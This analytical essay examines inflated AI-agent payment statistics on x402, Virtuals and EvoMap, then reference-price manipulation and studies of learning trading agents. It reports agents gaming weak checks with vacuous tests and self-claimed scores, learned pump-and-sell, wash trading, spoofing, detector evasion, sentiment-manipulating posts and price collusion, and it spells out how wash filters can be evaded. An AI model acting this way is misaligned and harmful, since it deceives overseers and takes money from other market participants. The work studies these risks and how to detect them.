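Programs now pay each other, and companies publish running totals of these payments. Most of the payments use *stablecoins*, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, and appear on blockchains, ledgers that anyone can read. One person can inflate the totals without altering the ledger by opening any number of *wallets*, or accounts on the ledger, and sending payments between them.

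### What x402 counts

x402 is a payment standard that launched in May 2025. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed it with the internet company Cloudflare. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, describes the steps. A program asks a server for something, such as a search result. The server answers with code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed permission to take that amount from its wallet. A third party called a *facilitator* then checks the permission, records the payment on the blockchain and pays the network fee.

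Each payment adds one to the transaction count and its amount to the dollar volume. The standard does not require an AI agent, and a simple script that makes the same payments leaves an identical record. According to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the seller receives the full amount, so a person who pays themselves gets everything back.

Several groups gain when the count rises. BeInCrypto's *AI Agent Economic Infrastructure Research Report*, from the investment firm OKX Ventures, attributes the late-2025 surge partly to facilitators competing for rankings on Dune, a site that charts blockchain data. It also cites a craze for joke tokens and expectations that several projects would soon issue their own tokens.

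### Agentic GDP

Virtuals Protocol is a platform where people create AI agents, trade tokens tied to them and have the agents hire one another. It publishes a total called *agentic GDP* (aGDP), which BlockEden.xyz (2026) defines as the combined economic output of autonomous agents. BlockEden.xyz put aGDP at $479 million in March 2026 and the agents' total revenue at $1.16 million, or about $413 of aGDP for every dollar of revenue.

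The gap is so wide because aGDP largely counts money that passes through agents. OKX Ventures found that three agents that carry out trades for users accounted for 84.9% of aGDP. The largest, Ethy AI, contributed $218 million but kept only 0.26% of what it handled, or about $570,000. National statisticians would count a broker's fee as output, but not the money the broker moves for clients.

Suppose someone has Ethy AI swap $10 million of one token for another and back, five times. If each swap counts in full, the ten trades add about $100 million to aGDP, or a fifth of the March total. Ethy AI charges about $260,000 in fees for the trades, which the person gets back if they own Ethy AI.

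Virtuals benefits from a high figure. Its goal for 2026 was an annual rate of more than $3 billion. Most of its income came from a 1% fee on trades in agent tokens, which people are more likely to buy if the agents seem productive. Kim (2026), in *OKX Ventures Maps AI Agent Economy as x402 Transactions Crater 92%*, put the market value of Virtuals' own token at about $600 million. By August 2026, according to *Virtuals Got Robinhood's Traffic and Kept Almost None of It* (2026), agents had earned roughly $4.5 million from 2.5 million jobs, while people had traded $15.24 billion of agent tokens.

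### A token that people minted by paying

In late 2025 much of x402's traffic came from PING, a joke token. Buyers got PING by making small x402 payments, which triggered the creation, or *minting*, of new tokens. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports that Chainalysis, a blockchain analytics firm, found that this made transaction counts jump. According to TFTC, weekly counts temporarily rose by more than 10,000%, or about a hundredfold.

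In the 2008 argument, an AI issues the dollars in which its own score is counted. PING instead inflated the number of x402 payments, because every new batch of PING required a payment. The dashboards counted those payments, not the PING itself. Buyers spent real money and received what they had paid for, so this wasn't wash trading, and a filter that looks for money returning to the buyer would probably not remove these payments. PING's creators may not have cared about x402's statistics, but anyone who read the payment count as a measure of AI agents buying services would have been badly misled.

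### From $24 million to $1.6 million

x402's own website reported $24 million of payments over 30 days, and the press repeated it as spending by AI agents. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compared this with blockchain records from the data firm Allium, which showed roughly $3 million for the same period. Artemis, another data firm, removed wash trades and got $1.6 million. Levine is a partner at a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency, so his interest would favour a larger number.

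Wash trades explain only about $1.4 million of the $22.4 million gap. The other $21 million is a disagreement about what the ledger contains before anyone filters it. Later figures have the same problem on a larger scale:

| Source | Period | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402 payments, minus identified wash trades and tests | $15.0 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | All payments through known x402 facilitators | $52.7 million |
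| Hodge | Same | The same, after three screens | $25.6 million |
| Hodge | Same | Screened payments that look like an agent's | $0.15–1.9 million |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Every payment with the same type of signature, on five blockchains | $2.59 billion |
| Bitquery | Same | The same, without one large contract | $317 million |

Visa commissioned its report with Artemis. Bitquery's total is much larger because it includes other services that use the same type of signed permission. The contract Bitquery singles out is a *bridge*, which moves stablecoins between blockchains, and it made up 88% of the total. Its transfers weren't staged, but they have nothing to do with agents.

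Hodge first screens out addresses that pay themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which removes about half the money. Hodge then applies two tests for whether an agent made the remaining payments. The looser test accepts any payer whose payments average less than a dollar and vary in size, and 7.5% passes. The stricter test also requires activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller, and only 0.6% passes. An agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would fail both tests, so the true share could be higher.

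Chainalysis found that payments of $1 or more had grown to 95% of the value of x402 payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic, and took this as a sign of practical use. But Bitquery treats large payments as a sign of a human buyer, because agents mostly pay fractions of a cent. The rise may therefore show that people have started using x402 for things other than agent payments.

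### How the filters work

Artemis sorts x402 transactions into "real" and "gamed". The research firm Four Pillars reports that gamed transactions averaged 63.94% of the total between 9 November 2025 and 7 February 2026, and peaked at 90.21% on one day. CryptoRank cites an Artemis estimate from December that 48% of transactions and 81% of dollar volume were gamed. By that estimate, the average gamed payment was more than four times as large as the average real one, which makes sense if someone is trying to inflate a dollar total with money they will get back.

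Vaughn divides the gamed category into self-dealing, where one wallet is both buyer and seller, and wash trading, where the seller's money cycles back through the system. In a wash trade, for example, wallet A might pay wallet B $100 for data, then B sends the $100 to wallet C, which returns it to A. No single payment looks odd, so the filter has to trace the money from wallet to wallet.

Artemis combines several such rules and keeps changing them. It doesn't publish the details, because projects could use them to avoid detection. Outsiders therefore can't check whether 64% is too high or too low, or whether the figure moved because behaviour changed or because the rules did.

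The analytics site x402watch, by contrast, publishes every threshold in its *Wash Filter Methodology* (2026). One rule flags a seller with at least ten buyers if the buyers make similar numbers of payments and either 80% of them typically pay the same amount or 70% of them start paying within the same half hour. This rule caught a seller with 60 buyers, 88% of whom had started within 30 minutes of each other. Publishing the thresholds lets anyone check that verdict, but it also reveals that using nine buyers per seller would have avoided this rule.

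A published rule can be harder to exploit if it uses a ratio. According to AntSeed, a protocol with its own payments between buyers and sellers, operators can use a fixed volume limit to work out how finely to split their activity. If the limit is $20,000 per seller, someone cycling $1 million can stay below it by spreading the money over 100 sellers at $10,000 each. Under a rule based on the share of money that returns to its source, every seller would still show nearly 100%.

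Even a well-designed filter has trouble with cases like one Four Pillars found on the Polygon blockchain. On 18 January 2026, 30 new wallets began sending one cent at a time to a single address. Over two weeks they made about 1.93 million payments, 91.8% of those in the sample, at almost identical rates around the clock, and then nearly stopped. The address belonged to a platform that charges AI agents for social media data, so this might have been a large test by real customers or an attempt to inflate the platform's numbers. Artemis's filter counted most of Polygon's payments in that fortnight as real. Bitquery's August figures include 5.7 million one-cent payments to the same address, worth $57,115 in all. Bitquery describes the money as cycling between a few hundred paying addresses and a few dozen receiving ones.

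That loop and one wallet on Base accounted for 83% of the agent payments Bitquery found. The wallet bought something from the same address about three times a second for 52 days.

### Counting buyers instead of payments

A simpler check is to ask how many different customers an agent has. A GitHub user, degenpepe7, in *Add wash trading detection*, applied it to about 657 active agents on Virtuals' leaderboard by dividing each agent's number of unique buyers by its number of transactions:

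| Buyers ÷ transactions | Label |
|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | Legitimate |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Mixed |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | Suspicious |
| Below 0.03 | Wash trading |

About 90% of the agents fell into the bottom two bands. Some of the highest-revenue agents had thousands of transactions but only one or two buyers.

The 90% is a poor estimate of how many agents were cheating. An honest agent that sells price data to 50 customers, each of whom buys 40 times, has a ratio of buyers to sales of 50 ÷ 2,000, or 0.025, and is labeled "wash trading". Its score would get worse the longer its customers stayed. A cheat who makes 100 purchases from 30 wallets scores 0.3 and passes. Thousands of sales to one or two buyers are much more suspicious, although a large customer or a service that buys on behalf of many users could produce the same pattern. RNWY, which ranks Virtuals' addresses by activity, found that one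 address handled 45% of all jobs, and thought it probably belonged to a heavily used utility agent.

### The arithmetic of a reward pool

Sellers are most tempted to fake sales when someone rewards them for sales volume. Suppose a protocol shares $100,000 among sellers in proportion to their sales, honest sales are $1 million, and each sale carries a 1% fee. A self-dealer who fakes *F* dollars of sales receives 100,000 × *F*/(1,000,000 + *F*) from the pool. It gets the purchase money back, so it pays only the fees, which are 0.01 × *F*.

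| Fake sales | Share of pool | Payout | Profit with 1% fee | Profit with 10% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 9.1% | $9,091 | $8,091 | −$909 |
| $1 million | 50.0% | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$50,000 |
| $2.16 million | 68.4% | $68,354 | $46,754 | −$147,646 |
| $5 million | 83.3% | $83,333 | $33,333 | −$416,667 |
| $9 million | 90.0% | $90,000 | $0 | −$810,000 |

With a 1% fee, the self-dealer profits most by faking about $2.16 million in sales, where one more fake dollar adds a cent to the payout and costs a cent in fees. The profit is about $46,800, and the honest sellers' share of the pool falls from $100,000 to about $31,600. If more self-dealers join, each earns less, but total fake sales keep growing. Newcomers can profit until total sales approach $10 million, of which $9 million would be fake.

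In general, with a pool *P*, honest sales *H* and a fee rate *f*, the most profitable amount to fake is √(*PH*/*f*) − *H*. This falls to zero when *f* reaches *P*/*H*, which is 10% here. The necessary fee rises as honest sales fall, so a young market is especially exposed. If honest sales were only $100,000, a 10% fee would again leave the self-dealer a profit of about $46,800, and only a fee of 100% would eliminate that profit.

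A fee high enough to stop the self-dealer also cancels the reward for honest sellers. At 10%, they pay $100,000 in fees on $1 million of sales and receive $100,000 from the pool. Any fee low enough to leave them better off also lets a self-dealer make money, because the formula treats both kinds of sale alike.

In February 2026, Virtuals announced that it would distribute up to $1 million a month to agents that sell services (SalesTechStar, *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*). The first round paid out half a million dollars on just over $1 million of revenue (The Bitcoin Street Journal, *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI*, 2026). Virtuals takes 10% of each job, so if it had shared the pool strictly by revenue, a fake dollar of sales would have cost 10 cents and earned up to about 50 cents. Some participants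 tried to manipulate the scheme, and Virtuals introduced an "Agent Score" to counter spam and farming.

In the second round, revenue rose to $2.8 million and the payout fell to about $200,000, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). The payout was about 7 cents per dollar of revenue, less than the 10% fee. However, Virtuals uses the fees to buy back agent tokens, so a self-dealer who owned a lot of the agent's token would recover some of the cost. For the third round, Virtuals planned to change the score to favour revenue from many different buyers and restrict concentrated spending. This is the right kind of remedy because it is meant to distinguish genuine sales from staged ones instead of charging a fee on all of them, but it will work only if it's hard to pose as many buyers.

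The two rounds together brought in about $4 million, compared with the $4.5 million that agents had earned in total by August. The $1.16 million that BlockEden.xyz reported for March can't include the second round. If these figures count the same thing, the agents earned most of their revenue while Virtuals was paying them a bonus for it.

A self-dealer pays almost nothing on x402, because the standard charges no fee and the facilitator pays the network cost. Bitquery found that on Base this cost was about a fifth of a typical payment but under 2% of the total value, so faking a large dollar volume with big payments is cheaper than faking a large number of payments with tiny ones.

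### Agents that vouch for their own work

EvoMap is a network where AI agents share instructions for solving problems, such as how to fix a particular software error. Agents earn credits when the network approves ("promotes") an item they have published, and more when other agents reuse it. For *Behind EvoMap* (2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues collected about 1.5 million published items from 128,054 agents over 47 days in February and March 2026. The network promoted 75% of the items, but other agents never used 98% of them. Agents therefore earned much of the credit for items no other agent used, which the Hayek machine's rules were designed to prevent.

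An item needs a quality score of at least 25 for promotion. The score combines usage, votes from other agents, freshness and an "intrinsic" part. But almost no items have any usage or votes, so the intrinsic part accounts for most of the score. Five of its six inputs are claims the publishing agent makes about itself, including how confident it is, how many times in a row the solution has worked and how few lines of code the solution changed.

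Each set of general instructions is supposed to include test commands that check whether the solution works. Ye and colleagues found that 66.0% had no test commands and another 18.2% had only trivial ones, such as printing a line of text, so at most 15.8% had a meaningful test. The researchers identified some of the trivial tests by running them in an empty environment without the solution, where a meaningful test would fail. The paper's summary describes the combined figure, over 84%, as items that pass vacuous tests, but most of those items had no tests at all.

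To see how far false claims could raise a score, the researchers opened new accounts and published summaries of academic papers as if they were solutions, varying the invented performance data. The summaries averaged 40.2 with the best possible claims, higher than about 75% of promoted solutions, 38.6 with typical claims, and 23.9 with the worst. The best claims added only 1.6 points over typical ones. It's more worrying that text which solved no software problem could outrank most promoted solutions. The claim about the size of the code change affected the score most, and the network can't check it because agents don't have to upload their full history of changes.

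Ye and colleagues recommend checking file changes with version-control software and running the tests independently. Running them would catch a missing or failing test, but not one that only prints text, because such a test always passes. To catch that kind, the network would also have to run each test without the solution, as the researchers did.

### Who did the staging

People were probably responsible for most of the staged payments on x402 and Virtuals. They clearly stood to gain from rankings, token launches and reward pools, and people had staged transactions before AI agents were involved. LooksRare and X2Y2, two marketplaces for digital collectibles, rewarded users for trading, and an analysis on Dune flagged 98% of LooksRare's volume and 85% of X2Y2's as wash trading. OKX Ventures reports that agents able to make their own economic decisions barely exist in the industry. Software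 carried out the staged payments, but a short script can send one cent to the same address every few seconds.

Some of the activity that filters remove wasn't meant to deceive anyone. Chainalysis found that new users often start by sending a payment to themselves to see whether it works. On one day in February 2026, x402 recorded 3.8 million transactions worth about $2 million, and Artemis's analysts attributed much of this to infrastructure testing and experiments, according to MEXC.

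None of these investigations identified an AI agent that had decided by itself to stage a transaction, but they couldn't rule it out either. A blockchain records which wallet paid, but not who or what decided to pay, or why. Hodge tested for agents only among the payments left after screening, so the results don't show who made the half that the screening removed.

EvoMap is the best candidate for misconduct by agents, because agents commonly write both the instructions and the tests. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents learn to get around the checks. But their data include only published items, not the agents' reasoning or their owners' instructions. An agent may leave out a test because it has learned that nobody checks, because its owner told it to publish as much as possible, or because its software doesn't require one. Only six promoted solutions made every claim needed to maximise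 the score, so few agents, if any, seem to have been optimising it deliberately. The missing tests look more like neglect that the network rewarded than an attempt to deceive it.

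## Reference prices and trading agents that learn to move them

Staged payments inflate a count of transactions, and a few trades or a false report can distort a *reference price*, a published price or rate that people use to value holdings or settle contracts. People manipulated these prices long before AI agents could trade, and two of their schemes show the main weaknesses.

### LIBOR, a rate built from estimates

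LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, estimated what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Every working day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it thought it could borrow. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, write that more than $300 trillion in loans relied on LIBOR. They attribute its weakness to the reporting banks' financial interest in the result.

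Discarding extreme estimates gave only limited protection, because a false estimate could still change which others were averaged. Suppose eight banks would honestly report 2.00%, 2.01% and so on up to 2.07%. The middle four average 2.035%. If the bank at 2.05% reports 1.90% instead, the administrator discards the false figure, but the 2.01% estimate moves into the middle four and the average falls to 2.025%. On $10 billion of contracts that settle on a three-month rate, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $250,000.

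Traders at several banks asked colleagues to shade the estimates in this way, and sometimes got help from other banks. Barclays agreed in 2012 to pay about $450 million, and banks paid regulators roughly $9 billion in all. Courts later overturned some of the criminal convictions. A London jury convicted Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, in 2015, and he spent five and a half years in prison. The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge had told the jury that an estimate influenced by the bank's trading positions could not be honest, instead of letting the jury decide. A US appeals court had already overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders in 2022, finding that prosecutors had not proved the estimates false. It is hard to show that a bank that said it could borrow at 2.03% would really have paid 2.04% if it didn't borrow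 anything.

### Mango Markets, a price built from trades

Mango Markets was a platform on the Solana blockchain where people could trade and borrow digital tokens. On 11 October 2022, a trader called Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts there. One account sold the other more than 480 million futures contracts on MNGO, the platform's own token, at about four cents each. If MNGO went up, the buying account would gain exactly what the selling account lost.

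Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the three exchanges from which Mango took its price, and the price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Every ten-cent rise added about $48 million to the winning account on paper. Mango let users borrow against such gains, so he borrowed and withdrew about $110 million in other tokens. When the price of MNGO collapsed, the losing account couldn't pay the winning one, and the people who had deposited the borrowed tokens bore the loss. He later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

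The scheme worked because Mango lent against the last price, even though nobody could have sold 480 million tokens near that price.

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but the judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because Mango had no rule against what Eisenberg did and Eisenberg had told it nothing false. He threw out the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district.

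### What manipulation is worth

A simple model shows when an agent has a reason to move a reference price. Suppose a contract pays the agent *N* times the reference price. Buying *q* shares raises the market price by λ*q*, where λ measures how easily the market moves. The agent's trades have weight *w* in the reference price, so the reference price rises by *w*λ*q* and the contract pays an extra *Nw*λ*q*.

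The agent pays more for each share as the price climbs, on average λ*q*/2 above the starting price. If the price falls back before it can sell, it loses λ*q*²/2 on the shares. Its gain is therefore

*Nw*λ*q* − λ*q*²/2.

The profit is greatest at *q* = *Nw*, where one more share adds as much to the cost as to the payment. The profit there is λ*N*²*w*²/2. The table uses a contract on 100,000 shares and a market where buying 1,000 shares raises the price by one cent.

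| Weight | Shares bought | Rise in market price | Rise in reference price | Extra payment | Trading loss | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 0.25 | 25,000 | $0.25 | $0.0625 | $6,250 | $3,125 | $3,125 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

Halving the weight cuts the profit to a quarter, because the agent buys half as many shares and each share moves the reference price half as much. But doubling the size of the contract restores the profit. Contracts that settle on a reference price are often worth far more than the trades that determine it, so limiting how many contracts one agent can hold may protect the price as effectively as a better formula.

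The formula also shows why thinly traded assets are attractive. The best number of shares to buy doesn't depend on λ, but the profit is proportional to it, so the same purchase earns ten times as much in a market where it moves the price ten times as far.

Reducing the weight never removes the incentive in this model, because the first few shares cost almost nothing in price impact. A trading fee of *c* per share removes it if *Nw*λ is less than *c*, because even the first share then loses money. In the example, *N*λ is $1, so a half-cent fee would stop manipulation only if the agent's weight was below 0.5%.

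### Real transactions, medians and longer windows

After the LIBOR scandal, regulators pushed for rates based on real transactions. Most US dollar contracts now use SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, and the banks stopped submitting estimates for dollar LIBOR in June 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates SOFR from overnight loans backed by US government debt, which total well over $1 trillion a day. It sorts the loans by interest rate and publishes the one in the middle, with half the dollars on either side. To lower SOFR, someone would have to lend a great deal of money at a bad rate. But SOFR doesn't measure the same thing as LIBOR. Lenders hold government debt as collateral, so the rate reflects little of how risky they think the banks are.

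Basing a reference price on real transactions makes manipulation expensive but not impossible. Shearer and colleagues note that US and UK regulators fined six banks over $5 billion for manipulating foreign exchange rates, which came from actual trades. So how easily a price can be manipulated also depends on the formula that combines the trades.

Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, consider a benchmark administrator who can't detect or deter traders who split one trade into many. If every trade counts equally, an agent that buys 1,000 shares one at a time is counted 1,000 times instead of once. A volume-weighted average weights each trade by its number of shares, so splitting a trade doesn't change its influence. Shearer and colleagues report that the volume-weighted average was the most robust of the formulas in that analysis.

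But a volume-weighted average lets an agent increase its own weight by trading more. Suppose honest traders exchange 900 shares at $10 and an agent buys 100 at $11, so the average is $10.10. The agent then trades another 700 shares between two of its own accounts at $11. The average rises to $10.47, and the extra trades cost only fees. A volume-weighted median, the kind SOFR uses, would still be $10. If the agent traded 200 more shares with itself at $11, it would account for over half the volume and the median would jump to $11.

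A designer can also combine prices from several markets. Mango did, and Eisenberg bought on all of them. Suppose a reference price combines three markets with no traders who profit by closing gaps between them. Under the same assumptions as before, a reference price from one market gives the agent a profit of 0.5 × λ*N*². With three markets, its best profit in the same units is:

| Formula | Agent can trade in one market | Agent can trade in all three | All three, and one moves 100 times as easily |
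|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted average | 0.06 | 0.17 | 5.67 |
| Median | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The median fully protects against an agent that can reach only one market, but an agent that can reach all three does better against the median than the average, because it needs to move only two of them. The strongest argument for medians is in the last column, where adding one thin market to an average makes manipulation more than ten times as profitable as when the reference price comes from a single deep market, since the agent can push the thin market's price almost as high as it likes. Weighting markets by volume would help, though volume can be faked.

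Averaging over a longer window has much the same effect as averaging over more markets. The main foreign exchange benchmark used trades from a single minute until 2015, when its administrator extended the window to five minutes. If the effect of each trade fades within a minute, an agent that buys in only one of the five minutes makes 1/25 of its former profit, because its trades have a fifth of their former weight in the average. If it buys in all five, it makes a fifth of its former profit. If its purchases raise the price permanently, it can buy at the start and gain nearly as much as before. A longer window also means the reference price is out of date. A lending platform that averaged prices over a day would have been harder for Eisenberg to exploit, but in a real crash it would have kept lending against collateral that had already lost its value.

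### Agents with a stake in the benchmark

People planned the LIBOR and Mango schemes. Researchers have since used simulated markets, where the right trades can move the price, to test whether programs that learn by trial and error find similar strategies.

The 2019 model by Shearer and colleagues comes closest to the arithmetic above. Ten background traders and one manipulator trade a security worth about 100,000, and the reference price is the volume-weighted average of all trades. The manipulator can own at most ten units of the security, but has a contract that pays or costs it 40 times the reference price. In this first version, the researchers wrote the manipulation strategy themselves. The manipulator shifted its order prices by a fixed amount in the direction that helped its contract, choosing among five amounts from 0 to 5,000. Every market they tried had an equilibrium in which it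 chose 2,500.

The agent lost money on its trades but made more than that on the contract. The background traders also gained, because the agent paid them too much or charged them too little. Whoever held the other side of the contract lost money, and might never have traded in that market. So the traders best placed to notice the manipulation had no financial reason to stop it.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning and found the same pattern of gains and losses. Nobody had to specify the manipulative orders in advance, but the researchers gave the manipulator a large stake in the benchmark, and the background traders followed simple rules that ignored the benchmark. The result shows that an agent with such a stake can learn to exploit it. Any agent whose owner values its holdings at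 a published price is in that situation.

### Agents that learn to pump and sell

Other researchers left out the contract and scored their agents on trading profit. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) asked whether an agent would discover manipulation if its builder had no such strategy in mind. The market had 900 simulated traders, who bought when the price was below a fixed fundamental value of 10,000, followed recent trends, and acted partly at random. The agent had 800 turns, and on each it could buy one share, sell one or do nothing.

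A genetic algorithm, which copies the most successful candidates and varies them at random, searched for the most profitable sequence of 800 actions. It tested 10,000 sequences in each of 1,500 generations, for a total of 15 million simulated markets. In the winning sequence, the agent bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders kept the price rising after the agent slowed its buying, and the agent sold to them at the higher price. The agent could not profit by inflating the value of shares left over at the end, because Mizuta valued them at 10,000 regardless of the market price.

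Mizuta also ran the search with prices that didn't respond to the agent's trades, as in *backtesting*, where developers test a strategy on historical prices. The agent then just bought shares while they were cheap. It couldn't discover manipulation because its trades couldn't move prices.

The comparison is informative, but the agent learned very little that it could use elsewhere. Every simulated market had the same traders and random numbers, so the algorithm was memorising the answer to one market. Mizuta ran the whole search once. One success is enough to show that such a discovery is possible, as Mizuta argued, but not how likely it is.

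In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a small neural network to trade in response to the market rather than from a fixed list. It traded for 2,000 days against 20,000 simulated retail traders, most of whom followed the last five days' returns. It learned a cycle of about 222 days: 26 days of heavy buying, 38 days of buying and selling at once to push the price up, 130 days of selling and 28 days of waiting. Across 20 runs, it earned an average of 37.7%, while buying and holding the shares lost 33.4%.

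The agent's simultaneous buying and selling is wash trading, and it pushed the price up because the researchers had built that effect into the market. The agent did not depend on the effect. When they removed it without retraining the agent, the average return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, and the agent completed fewer cycles. The original reward also seems to have included a bonus for completing cycles, but a version trained without the bonus still produced 6 to 11 cycles, which suggests that the bonus was not the cause.

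The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Zhou and colleagues argue that the cycles require a square-root rule for price impact, under which a large order moves the price less per share than a small one. But they say in one place that a market of retail traders would be completely stable if impact were proportional to order size, and in another that it would become unstable.

### Profit from price impact alone

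An agent can also profit when nobody follows trends, if small trades move the price more per share than large ones. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, using a simulated market with 21 trading steps in which the agent had to start and finish with no shares.

Prices here are in ten-thousandths of a currency unit. In their market, buying one share permanently raises the price by 1, but buying a tenth of a share still raises it by 0.79. Each order also has a temporary cost per share of 3 times the number of shares in it. If the agent buys a tenth of a share at each of the first 20 steps, the price rises by nearly 16, and the agent pays on average 7.8 above the starting price. It then sells both shares together at a temporary cost of 6 each, receiving 9.9 above the starting price. Its total profit is about 4, which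 the price fall caused by its sale doesn't reduce because the agent has already sold.

The agent in the study learned this pattern from 500 practice rounds, seeing only its holdings, the time and the price. In 1,000 test rounds at medium volatility, its average profit was about 5 in the same units. A rival method used the correct equations but had to estimate the numbers in them from sample orders. At medium volatility, it lost money with 500 sample orders and made about 1 with 5,000. At low volatility, with 5,000 sample orders, it made 13, compared with the learning agent's 5.

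The agent may have discovered little of this for itself. The reward at each step was the price times the number of shares bought, minus a trading cost, so buying raised the reward even though it costs money. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first instead. The simulation's rules also forced the final trade that closed the position, but the agent still had to learn how much to buy at a time.

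The study also suggests that profits would not come easily in real markets. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their highest volatility level on Microsoft's shares, and at that level the agent made no statistically significant profit. Neither did a strategy that used the true equations and numbers, because random price movements were much larger than the gain.

In this experiment and in Mizuta's, the agents made profits that were real within the simulation, at the expense of other traders. An owner who asked for trading profit got it, so these agents are more like the one that sells a refurbished laptop as new than the one that edits its balance. They matter for reference prices because they learned to move a price by trading, which is the skill needed to manipulate a reference price. An agent with that skill and a contract like the one in Shearer's model could use it against anyone who relies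 on the price.

### Learning to spoof, and learning not to

*Spoofing* means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. For example, a trader who owns shares might place large bids just below the current price. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the large bids.

In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) first ran a hand-built spoofer in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. It harmed the ten high-frequency traders who watched the list of outstanding orders. The other thousand did slightly better, presumably because those ten had been exploiting them. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learning agent whose reward was its realised profit or loss minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. The agent found that spoofing was the most profitable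 strategy without any instruction to spoof.

The agent had only six possible actions, including placing bids slightly below the market, refreshing them and cancelling them. Byrd had checked beforehand that a fixed spoofing strategy using these actions would make money. The agent therefore started with the actions it needed for profitable spoofing, and an agent that had to choose from every possible order would have to search much longer to find such a strategy.

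To discourage spoofing, Byrd trained a detector on about 2.6 million sequences of 20 actions, 3.2% of them from the hand-built spoofer. The detector scored how closely each sequence resembled spoofing, from 0 to 1. One version of the remedy multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by one minus this score, so a $100 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $10. Another checked each action before the agent took it. If adding the action to the agent's recent history produced a sequence that looked like spoofing, the agent became less likely to choose that action. With this guidance, the agent avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though less than spoofing would have earned.

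The second version multiplies an action's estimated value by one minus the detector's score. This works as intended only when the estimated value is positive. With a score of 0.9, a value of +2 falls to +0.2, which makes the action less likely, but a value of −2 rises to −0.2, which makes it more likely. Subtracting a penalty instead would avoid this.

A larger worry is that an agent may learn to fool the detector, as the block-moving agent in the DeepMind experiment did. Byrd cites earlier work in which researchers trained a spoofer to evade a detector. The spoofer learned to make its orders look like those of a market maker, a firm that routinely offers both to buy and to sell. Byrd's detector learned from a single hand-written style of spoofing, so it might miss another style even without any deliberate disguise.

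### A trader that controls a language model

Spoofing misleads other traders through orders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading agent post on social media as well as trade. About every 30 seconds the agent, again a reinforcement learning program, chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1 that set the mood of a post. Meta's Llama 3.2, a small language model, then wrote the post. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the mood number meant.

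A second agent read a sample of posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall mood. The two agents traded in a simulation that replayed real orders for eight US stocks and one fund on five days. All the posts stayed offline, which Byrd says was to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

The trader's average profit was about $533 when it couldn't post and $803 when it could, an increase of 50%. It did better on seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that it learned to use the posts to influence the other agent's trades.

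That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Results varied by thousands of dollars between trials. If the 180 trials in each condition count as independent, the difference of $270 is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The other agent's average loss grew by only about $2.50, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from elsewhere. The trader may have used the other agent to nudge the price and then sold to the replayed orders, which couldn't react. Byrd measured these results on the same periods the trader had learned from. The other agent also followed a fixed rule, and an agent that could learn might have started to ignore the posts.

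### Manipulation without intent

US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intent to cancel it. Byrd points out that guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, excludes reckless conduct, so a firm whose agent learned to spoof by accident might not have broken the rule. Mizuta describes the same gap for manipulation in general and proposes a legal duty on builders to prevent manipulation. The LIBOR and Mango cases suggest that prosecution could be hard, since courts overturned convictions even of people who had discussed or planned what they did.

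In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system, warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It added that AI could facilitate collusion or manipulation without the people in charge intending it or knowing about it. The committee did not report a case. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), academic research presented at the European Central Bank's 2026 forum on central banking, described simulations in which reinforcement learning traders colluded and even manipulated prices for profit. Outside finance, language models running simulated vending machines have also colluded to fix prices.

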